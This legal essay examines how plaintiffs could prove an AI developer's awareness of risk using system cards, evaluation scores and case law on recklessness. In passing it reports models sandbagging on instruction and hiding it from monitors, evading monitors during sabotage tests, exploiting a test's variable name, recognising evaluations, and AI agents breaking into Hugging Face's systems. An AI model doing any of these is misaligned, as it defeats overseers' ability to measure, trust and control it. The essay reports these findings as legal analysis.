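# Proving AI developers' awareness of risk from system cards, evaluations and executive statements

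## What recklessness requires to be proved

The law treats recklessness as a state of mind worse than carelessness but less bad than intent. In most legal systems that use the term, a person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk to others and go ahead without good reason. The concept is particularly relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence because they write down, and often publish, a great deal about the dangers of their own products. A developer usually issues a system card with a new model, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Much of this material comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some comes from red teams, who try to make a model fail or misbehave before anyone else does. The companies also hold internal reports and messages, and some of their executives have talked publicly about catastrophe.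 If a model later contributes to deaths or large losses, the victims will want to use all of this to show that the company was aware of the risk it was taking.

Whether a victim or prosecutor must prove that an AI developer was aware of a risk depends on what they are seeking. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes negligence as the default standard for AI developers in the United States. A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, whether or not it was aware of the risk, so a victim who wants only compensation usually doesn't need to prove awareness. Awareness matters when the victim also wants punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensation, and when a prosecutor considers certain criminal charges. As of 2024, the paper reports little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose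 models. A court would therefore start from rules in cases about prison wardens, skiers, insurers and drunk drivers.

### The four elements

The most influential American definition is section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The Code has no legal force of its own, but some states, including New Jersey, have enacted its definitions of mental states with few changes. Those definitions are the part of the Code that has most shaped American criminal law, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022). Under the Code, a person acts recklessly who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the harm will result. The disregard must also be "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.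 A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk, that the risk was substantial, that it was unjustified, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation.

Awareness is the only one of the four that depends on the defendant's actual state of mind. Proving that the defendant could have seen the danger is not enough.

The Code puts no number on a "substantial" risk. The standard illustration is *People v. Hall* (2000), in which Nathan Hall, skiing on Vail mountain, hit and killed another skier and was charged with reckless manslaughter. The lower courts dismissed the charge, reasoning that skiing the way Hall did was not "likely" to kill anyone. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed, holding that a risk well below 50 percent can be substantial if the possible harm is grave enough. Its example was a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. That reasoning supports calling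 a small chance of disaster substantial, but the court set no minimum probability, and one in six is a far higher chance of death than a developer is likely to concede for any single release.

A risk is unjustifiable when the reason for taking it is not good enough. A surgeon may attempt an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient would die without it. For an AI developer, the argument will be about the model's value and how difficult it would have been to make it safer. A fair assessment usually compares the release with one that included the precaution the company skipped. If two more weeks of work on a filter would have removed most of the danger, the model's benefits do little to excuse releasing it without that work.

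Deciding whether a developer's conduct was a gross deviation involves comparing it with what others do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. The same comparison bears on recklessness, though the bar is higher. A developer whose rivals release models after similar results will say that its conduct was ordinary. That argument has some force, but a jury may conclude that the whole industry is behaving badly.

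### One failed test, several states of mind

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model will help a novice break into a water plant's control system. Company policy requires the model to refuse at least 99 times in 100, but it refuses only 70 times. The company releases the model, a user follows the model's instructions, and people in a small town fall ill.

The company was negligent if nobody responsible took in the result but a careful company would have. For example, the score may have sat in a spreadsheet that no one opened before the launch. In the Code's terms, the company "should be aware" of the risk. (Because the Code defines crimes, it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care even for negligence. In an ordinary civil suit, a lack of reasonable care is enough.) The company was reckless if the people who approved the release had read the score, understood that the model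 would give this help to strangers, and released it anyway to meet a launch date.

Knowledge is a more demanding standard than recklessness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows that a harm will result when he is aware that it is "practically certain". Seeing a model fail thirty times in a hundred does not make a developer practically certain that an attack will follow, but watching one customer use it against a particular plant, and leaving the account open, might. People say "they knew" in both situations, in lawsuits as well as in everyday speech. A plaintiff who says that a company knew its model was dangerous is normally alleging awareness of a risk, which is all the plaintiff needs for recklessness. Proof of knowledge would also suffice, because the Code lets proof of a worse state of mind stand in for a lesser one.

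Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, applies these distinctions to companies' own test data. In one example, a carmaker deploys a perception model in snow although it validated the model only on sunny-weather data and the model showed a high error rate in simulated winter conditions. This is a convincing case of recklessness, because the company has a bad result for the conditions in which it uses the product. In another example, a medical device maker's reliable monitoring system returns a failure rate of 0.1% against a tolerance of 0.05%, and Perrier concludes too quickly that failing to act would be recklessness rather than mere negligence. The reading makes the company aware that its device fails too often, but a jury would still have to find that the extra risk was substantial and that carrying on was a gross deviation. Perrier also counts the release of a high-stakes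 system with no validation as evidence of recklessness. On the Code's definition, that looks more like negligence, unless someone at the company realised what the untested system might do.

Hall's trial showed how much awareness matters. Stetson University's *People v. Hall Sample Case Brief* describes him as a former ski racer with training in ski safety, so the prosecution had a good argument that he must have understood the danger. The jury acquitted him of reckless manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2002). Juries do not give reasons, but the main difference between those two offences is whether the defendant perceived the risk or only should have. Hall's expertise was enough to get the recklessness charge to a jury but not to secure a conviction on it. Prosecutors of an AI company could get the same result, even though its staff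 are experts almost by definition.

### When "should have known" is enough

Some courts require proof that the defendant was aware of the risk, a standard called subjective recklessness. Others apply an objective standard, under which a person can be reckless about a danger he never noticed if it was obvious enough.

English courts applied an objective test of criminal recklessness for two decades, then abandoned it. In *R v G*, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had appreciated the risk. But the judge followed an earlier decision, *R v Caldwell*, and directed the jury to ask whether the risk was obvious. The jury convicted. In 2003 the House of Lords,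 then the highest English court, quashed the convictions and overruled *Caldwell*. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases* (2024), a person is now reckless about a result if he realises that it might happen and goes ahead anyway, when taking that chance is unreasonable given what he knows of the situation. The English test does not require the risk to be substantial or the conduct to be a gross deviation from the expected standard, so once English prosecutors have proved awareness, they have less left to prove than American prosecutors.

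The leading U.S. discussion of recklessness is the Supreme Court's decision in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman in federal prison, alleged that another inmate beat and raped her after she was placed in the general population of a higher-security penitentiary. The Constitution makes prison officials liable for "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's safety, which the Court equated with recklessness. In civil law, recklessness generally includes acting despite a high risk "that is either known or so obvious that it should be known", while criminal law generally requires awareness of the risk. The Court chose the criminal definition. An official must know facts from which someone could infer a substantial risk of serious harm, and "he must also draw the inference."

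Thirteen years later, in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court instead gave recklessness its objective, civil meaning. The case concerned a federal law that requires an insurer to notify customers when it charges them more because of a credit report, and that sets heavier damages for "willful" failures. The court read "willful" to include reckless violations. Safeco had misread the statute but still won, because the text was unclear, no appeals court had ruled on the point, and the responsible agency had given no authoritative guidance, so the misreading was not objectively unreasonable. Under an objective test, a developer could therefore be liable for a danger that its staff overlooked, but could also escape liability if its position was defensible at the time.

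The Supreme Court has since moved back towards requiring awareness under one statute, the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. In 2023 it tied recklessness under that act to what the defendant actually believed, but Arnold & Porter's *Is There FCA Objective Recklessness* (2024) points out that the Court did not decide whether an obvious risk alone could ever suffice. Bexis, writing on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, explains that the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs that courts often follow, recognises both kinds of recklessness. Under the *Restatement*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a high risk, or if they have the relevant facts but fail to appreciate the risk when a reasonable person would. Rapp complains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that judges have struggled to interpret recklessness precisely for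 two hundred years.

The choice of test can decide a case. The Fifth Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, vacated a ruling against an official because the trial judge had asked whether the official "knew or should have known" of the danger. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) has since required a plaintiff to show that the defendant actually knew that his own acts or omissions created the risk. Both cases were constitutional claims against officials, and neither binds a court hearing a claim against a company. A developer's lawyers could still use the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning to argue that believing AI is dangerous in general is different from being aware that releasing this model, with these safeguards, endangered people.

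### How a plaintiff proves awareness

Defendants seldom admit they knew of a risk, so courts routinely have to decide without an admission whether they did. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how to do this in *Farmer*.

A jury may infer awareness from circumstances. If a danger was "longstanding, pervasive, well-documented", or prison staff had already remarked on it, and the official had been exposed to that information, a jury may conclude that he must have known. The justices took this wording from the officials' brief. In the water-plant example, the circumstantial evidence might be the test report, the email sending it to the head of the launch team, and the minutes of a meeting where that person discussed it.

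The obviousness of a risk supports the same inference but never compels it. Officials can answer that they did not have the underlying facts, or that they had the facts but believed, "albeit unsoundly", that the risk was insubstantial or nonexistent. This is probably the part of the opinion most useful to an AI developer, which could admit every score in its own reports and say that its staff honestly thought the test exaggerated the danger. The belief must be real but need not be reasonable, although a jury is less likely to accept that people held a belief for which they had poor grounds. The answer also does not help a defendant who strongly suspected the truth and refused to confirm it, which lawyers call willful blindness.

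A defendant who responded reasonably to a known risk is not liable, even if the harm happened anyway. If the developer in the example had added a filter, repeated the test, seen 99 refusals in 100 and watched for misuse after the release, its awareness of the original result would not help the plaintiffs much. They would have to argue that the response was inadequate, which is harder and more technical than arguing that the developer was aware of the risk.

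The plaintiff also does not need to show that the defendant believed harm would occur, or could have named the victim or the attacker. The justices cited a 1944 Massachusetts decision upholding the manslaughter conviction of a nightclub owner who had failed to protect his patrons from fire. He could not have known who would light the match. By the same reasoning, a developer that is aware that strangers may use its model to attack water plants can be reckless without knowing which stranger or which plant.

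### Where awareness decides the outcome

The most likely setting is a claim for punitive damages in California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters. Section 3294 of the state's Civil Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code § 3294* (2026), allows such damages if the plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, which California judges tell juries means highly probable. This standard is stricter than the one for compensation, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but less strict than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An employer pays punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, a director or a managing agent (an employee with real authority over company policy) was personally involved in one of the ways the section lists.

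Malice includes an intention to injure. It also includes, in FindLaw's wording, "despicable conduct" carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". The California Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979) that a drunk driver who does not wish to hurt anyone can still act with malice if the circumstances show a conscious disregard of the probable dangerous consequences. The notes to the state's model jury instructions, in Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017), use nearly the same formula but also require the defendant to have willfully failed to avoid those consequences.

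Conscious disregard closely resembles the awareness that the Model Penal Code requires, but the California test is stricter in two ways. The conduct must be despicable, a term of moral condemnation with no counterpart in the Code, and its dangerous consequences must be *probable*, whereas Colorado accepted a probability well below 50 percent. A company that knowingly ran a one percent risk of killing thousands of people might well be reckless under the reasoning in *Hall*. In California it could at least argue that the consequences were not probable, and a drunk-driving case offers little guidance on a small chance of an enormous harm.

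A plaintiff can also rely on section 3294's definition of fraud, which includes the deliberate concealment of a material fact known to the defendant. A developer might face that claim as well if it told customers its model was safe while holding results that showed otherwise. This claim also depends on what the company knew, but the knowledge is of a fact rather than a future harm.

The criminal charge people usually have in mind is manslaughter. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly causes a death commits manslaughter, and the prosecution must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt. In California, involuntary manslaughter is based on criminal negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have known. Prosecutors there must prove actual awareness of the danger to life only when they charge murder without an intent to kill. English law also has a form of manslaughter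 based on gross negligence. In those jurisdictions, an internal warning would still help a prosecutor, but a manslaughter case could succeed without one.

### How the evidence reaches a court

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant allegedly did. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case at the outset, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A refusal to dismiss therefore does not establish that any of the allegations are true. Plaintiffs depend heavily on published material such as system cards and interviews at this stage, since they have usually seen little else.

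The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Much of the best evidence of awareness appears only at this stage. In *Farmer*, for example, the plaintiff asked for records that she said would show that the officials knew of the prison's history of assaults. The trial judge refused the request and ruled against her, relying on the fact that she had never complained to the officials about her safety. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, partly so that the judge could reconsider her request.

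The main obstacle to showing a document to a jury is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement that someone made out of court and that a party offers to prove that its content is true. American courts generally exclude it because the person who made the statement was not under oath or facing cross-examination at the time. English civil courts have admitted hearsay since the Civil Evidence Act 1995 and decide how much weight to give it.

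The hearsay rule does not exclude a statement by a party, or by someone the party authorised to speak for it, when an opponent offers it. Victims can therefore use a developer's system card to prove that the model failed a test. The developer would need a witness or a hearsay exception to use the card as proof that its safeguards worked, because it would be offering its own statement in its own favour. Federal courts also admit an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns the employee's work and was made during the employment. California courts look more closely at whether the employee had authority to speak for the company on the subject, so an engineer's chat message may be easier to admit in federal court than in California state court.

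Warnings from outsiders are admissible on a different ground. For example, an independent researcher might email the developer's head of safety before the release to report that the model gives working instructions for attacking water plants. The email is hearsay if the plaintiffs offer it to prove that the model does so, but not if they offer it to prove that the head of safety had received a warning, because the warning would have put that person on notice whether or not the researcher was right. The judge can admit the email as evidence of the warning and instruct the jury not to use it as evidence of what the model does. The plaintiffs then need other evidence that the danger was real, such as the company's own test results or testimony from an expert who has examined the model. They also need to show that the head of safety read the email while there was still time to stop the release.

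## System cards and published evaluation results

A system card is easier to use against a developer than a warning from an outsider. The company ran or commissioned the tests, its staff wrote up the results, and a plaintiff can offer the card as the company's own statement. Somebody at the company had also almost certainly read it. But some statements in a card are much stronger evidence of awareness than others, and some help the developer.

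System cards have grown into long technical documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate parts on training data, the company's own use of its models, dangerous capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Its Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds in these areas and calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic had a comparable system of AI Safety Levels when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

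### Test scores

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice with the laboratory problems involved in creating a known biological threat. For one test, PhD-level virologists wrote 322 questions about laboratory problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, roughly the level that the best fifth of those virologists reached, and Astra scored almost 56 percent.

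| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

These numbers prove that OpenAI knew its model beat most experts at certain written questions, but not that anyone there believed a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI describes the link between the two as a hypothesis. It tests for hands-on laboratory skill because it thinks that skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. A score supplies the underlying facts, but *Farmer* also requires proof that the developer drew the inference from them.

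The result of the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Astra's raw score was well below the threshold, largely because it refused to answer many of the questions. A user who got round the refusals might receive better answers, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. That score, 90 percent, was above the threshold. A developer that relied only on the raw score, knowing that refusals had lowered it, would struggle to say that the test had reassured it. But a defendant could fairly point out that 90 percent is an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

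### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third safety level, ASL-3, which it had never applied to a model before. It called this precautionary because it had not established that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. But it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. Its doubt came partly from a small trial, described in the model's system card, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring such a weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 percent of the marks, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent.

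OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* said OpenAI would treat the product as High for biology although the company did "not have definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

A plaintiff does not need definitive evidence, because someone who writes that a danger may exist is aware that it may. But "cannot rule out" is weak evidence because it sets no lower limit on the probability. A developer could write it whether it put the chance at one in three or one in ten thousand, and it will say that it meant something like the latter and acted out of caution. To answer that, plaintiffs need the results behind the sentence. Anthropic's trial gives them some support because it measured a large difference between the two groups, though it tested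 only written plans and the margin of error on each average was about 13 points either way.

The phrase "cannot rule out" can also raise the question of willful blindness. If a company wrote that it could not rule out a danger and then cancelled an experiment that would have settled the question, a jury might conclude that it preferred not to find out. Neither Anthropic's decision nor OpenAI's looks like that, because both companies applied the stricter safeguards as though the danger were real.

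### Ratings

A rating under a safety framework comes closest to a written record of the inference that *Farmer* requires. When OpenAI rates a model High for biology, it records a judgement either that the model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats or that OpenAI should act as if it can. OpenAI made the second kind of judgement about GPT-6 Astra, observing that three of the four biology tests were above their thresholds and deciding to treat the model as High as a precaution. In cybersecurity it went further and determined that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

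The evidence for the Critical rating was much more direct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a web page.

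Anyone at OpenAI who had read this would find it hard to say that they thought the model's hacking ability was hypothetical. Even so, a capability rating does not estimate the chance that somebody will be hurt. The published Astra results reflect the fuller access that OpenAI gives to selected security specialists under its Daybreak Blue programme, and ordinary customers get a more restricted version. The rating proves that the company was aware of what the model could do if the restrictions failed, but not how likely the company thought such a failure was.

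The ratings have continued to rise. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology when it launched them on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for self-improvement.

### Risks that a developer calls low

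Developers also publish conclusions that favour them. In October 2025 Anthropic reported a very low but not completely negligible risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe. It reached nearly the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

These sentences are good evidence for a defendant who says it honestly believed the risk was insubstantial. The hearsay rule does not necessarily exclude them, because Federal Rule of Evidence 803(3) makes an exception for statements of the speaker's state of mind at the time. A judge could therefore admit them as evidence of what the company believed, but not as proof that the belief was correct.

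A company that has assessed a risk and called it "very low" cannot later say that it never considered the risk. Even a very low risk may be too high if the possible harm is large enough, as the reasoning in *People v. Hall* suggests. A plaintiff can also check the premises of the company's conclusion against what its staff knew. Anthropic's 2025 argument relied partly on Claude Opus 4 being unable to carry out complicated sabotage without detection. A developer could not safely assume the same of a later model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to perform sabotage. A "low risk" conclusion would do little to protect the people who signed it if they had already seen a result that contradicted one of its premises.

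### Warnings about the tests themselves

Most cards contain a general warning that testing is imperfect. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a "lower bound" on what Astra can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. Some warnings are more specific. In one biology test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five protein designs would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a variable name in the test's software contained "single_true". OpenAI also found that when its researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the company's monitors might not catch it.

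Such warnings weaken a good score as a defense. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four of the current tests for designing dangerous new biology. If somebody used it for that purpose anyway, OpenAI would cite the scores and the plaintiffs would cite the company's doubts about tests of this sort. Specific doubts would carry more weight, because a sentence that a company attaches to every test it runs proves only that it was aware that tests have limits, not that it was aware of a particular danger. The finding about deliberate underperformance is also limited evidence. Astra underperformed on instruction, so the finding shows OpenAI was aware that the model could hide an ability, but not that OpenAI was aware of it having done so in other tests.

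In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. A developer that publishes this finding for several models in a row may find it increasingly difficult to present a reassuring score as conclusive.

### Reading one passage in full

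OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that tests over the previous few days had "led us to conclude last night that we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. Suppose that in October a criminal group used Astra to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's well-protected network and shut the hospital down, and patients died as a result.

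The passage describes the risk precisely. OpenAI defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. The hospital attack fits that definition. It would not fit if the group had broken in with a stolen password and used Astra to write the ransom note. If the hospital had been running old software with well-known flaws, the plaintiffs would do better to rely on OpenAI's High rating of earlier models, since weaker models could already help with such attacks.

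The date is also unusually exact, since "last night" was 6 August, four weeks before the release. By 1 September OpenAI had gone from saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra met the threshold to saying it believed Astra did. It had also named two routes to serious harm, malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. So when the company released the model on 3 September, it was aware of the ability and of how criminals might use it. The passage would not help someone Astra had harmed during internal testing in July, unless other documents showed that OpenAI had suspected the ability earlier.

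The plaintiffs would still have to prove that OpenAI was aware on 3 September that a substantial risk remained after its safeguards. The August post does not prove this, and in the September post the company says the safeguards were enough. That statement would probably be the main point in dispute.

### Dates, revisions and later fixes

A system card proves awareness only from the date its contents support. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 five months after releasing the model. Somebody injured in either interval would need drafts, test logs or messages to show that the company already had the information. Those records often exist, because a company has to run a test before it can publish the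 results, but the plaintiff has to obtain them.

Cards also change after publication. On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment results that an absence of failures in testing did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Later that month it corrected some health-related scores from a misconfigured test. A plaintiff who quotes the current card to prove what OpenAI was aware of on release day may be quoting a sentence added later. OpenAI's public change log makes that mistake easy to catch.

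An evaluation published after a model's release can still help prove the developer's awareness of risk if the harm happens after publication. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it at any time, so each new result bears on the decision to keep offering it. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. AISI's report cannot show what OpenAI was aware of when it released either model. If OpenAI leaves access unchanged and an attack follows in 2027, the report is evidence that OpenAI had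 notice. However, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and OpenAI would say that the public product is different.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 separately limits the use of fixes made after an injury. If a fix would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it as evidence of negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists mainly so that people do not put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. Recklessness is a form of culpable conduct, so the victims in the water-plant example could not argue that the developer must have been reckless because it installed a better filter the following week.

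The bar does not cover a filter that the developer installed before the attack, even if an earlier incident prompted it. A plaintiff may also use a later fix for other purposes, such as proving that a better filter was feasible if the developer disputes that. Several courts distinguish the fix from the investigation that led to it. The First Circuit held in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992) that the rule did not exclude an analysis made after an accident. If a developer retests its model after a death, a court may therefore admit the results but exclude evidence of the improvements the developer made in response.

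Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code is a similar provision that applies in state courts. The California Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that section 1151 does not apply to claims of strict product liability, which do not depend on fault. If a plaintiff brings such a claim and also seeks punitive damages, the judge may have to tell jurors that they can consider a later fix when deciding whether the product was defective but not when deciding whether the company consciously disregarded a risk.

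### The safeguards defence

A developer's best defence is usually in the same system card that records the dangerous capability, because the card also records what the company did about it, and a reasonable response is a defence under *Farmer*. Plaintiffs cannot easily keep that part from the jury. If one side introduces part of a statement, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets the other require the introduction of any other part that fairness requires. Since December 2023, this has applied even if the other part is hearsay.

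OpenAI would have plenty of evidence that it responded reasonably to the risk, and a jury could well agree. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and added monitoring that can stop a task automatically. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a simulated environment designed to induce models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI can add that the same abilities help defenders find and repair flaws, which bears on whether the remaining risk was justified.

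The 91.5 percent figure also means that 8.5 percent of the requests got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance, eight attempts would give an attacker a better-than-even chance of success (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one trick may resist others like it. OpenAI had also chosen difficult prompts, and its public product has further filters behind the model's own refusals. Still, the calculation shows why plaintiffs would ask for the results of repeated attacks on the whole system. A company that knew its full set of safeguards failed against a persistent attacker could not rely merely on having safeguards.

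GPT-6.2 is a harder case. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and notes that this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI found the weakness and acted on it, which helps its defence. But a plaintiff could argue that the company was aware that a safeguard had weakened while the model had become more capable. The outcome would depend on how much of the weakness remained and whether the people who approved the release had been told.

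Safeguards also have to address the risk that materialised. Strong protection against hackers is no answer to a claim that a chatbot encouraged someone to kill himself. But a system card can describe protective measures for hundreds of pages, and a jury could easily get the general impression that the developer was careful.

A developer that did not follow its own framework is in a weaker position. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work on their own for long periods. If OpenAI honestly read the requirement that way, the release proves little about its awareness of danger. If internal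 messages showed that staff believed the requirement applied and released the model anyway, the framework would be some of the best evidence against the company, because it would show that OpenAI had decided in advance which precautions the risk called for.

Companies can also change their own safety standards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in May 2025 that about a week before applying its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered certain thefts by employees. A company may have good reasons to drop a requirement that it cannot meet or that adds little, but the change still proves that somebody considered the danger and decided to accept it. That would matter if an employee later stole the model.

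A developer also can't escape liability by showing that its safeguards matched those of its rivals. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 decision against a tugboat owner whose boats had no working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues conclude that courts ask what was reasonable, not merely what was common. That case was about negligence. To prove recklessness, the plaintiff would also have had to show that the owner was aware of the danger of sailing without a radio.

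The same difficulty affects the proposal in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the developer's standard of care. This could work well for negligence. It is less useful for recklessness, since a system may be poorly protected either because its developers understood the danger and ignored it or because they never noticed it.

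### Lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths

The most advanced attempts to use a developer's testing against it concern suicide rather than weapons or hacking. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 2024 to beat a Google announcement, squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and overruled staff who asked for more time. Seven more suits, filed in California in November 2025, repeated the allegation about shortened testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says he broke its terms of use.

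Shortened testing does not by itself prove awareness. A company that skips a test may not know what the test would have found, which suggests negligence. The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff is more important because, if true, it would mean that someone had told him the testing was inadequate. The plaintiffs would still need to connect that warning to the harm that occurred. For example, if staff wanted another week to test whether the model would help with biological weapons, they would not have been warning him about its conversations with suicidal teenagers.

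The Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o's handling of self-harm with single prompts, on which it scored perfectly, and that when the company later tested longer conversations, the model's score on requests for self-harm instructions fell to 73.5 percent. If true, this is strong evidence that the model was less safe in long conversations like Adam's. It is weaker evidence of awareness, because OpenAI published the later figure with GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after he died. The plaintiffs need an earlier test, or an earlier message from someone who realised that single prompts were the wrong measure.

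GPT-4o's system card, an older document, may help them more. OpenAI published it in August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch. The company wrote that some testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, and that it intended to study emotional reliance further. This shows that OpenAI was aware before Adam began using ChatGPT that users could become attached to GPT-4o, but not that it was aware such attachment might contribute to a suicide.

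State governments have since sued as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and they accuse it of rushing releases without enough testing. They also cite the company's own admissions about an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The states thus rely on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it had allegedly learned. A plaintiff can often plead this difference without proving that the company foresaw a particular death.

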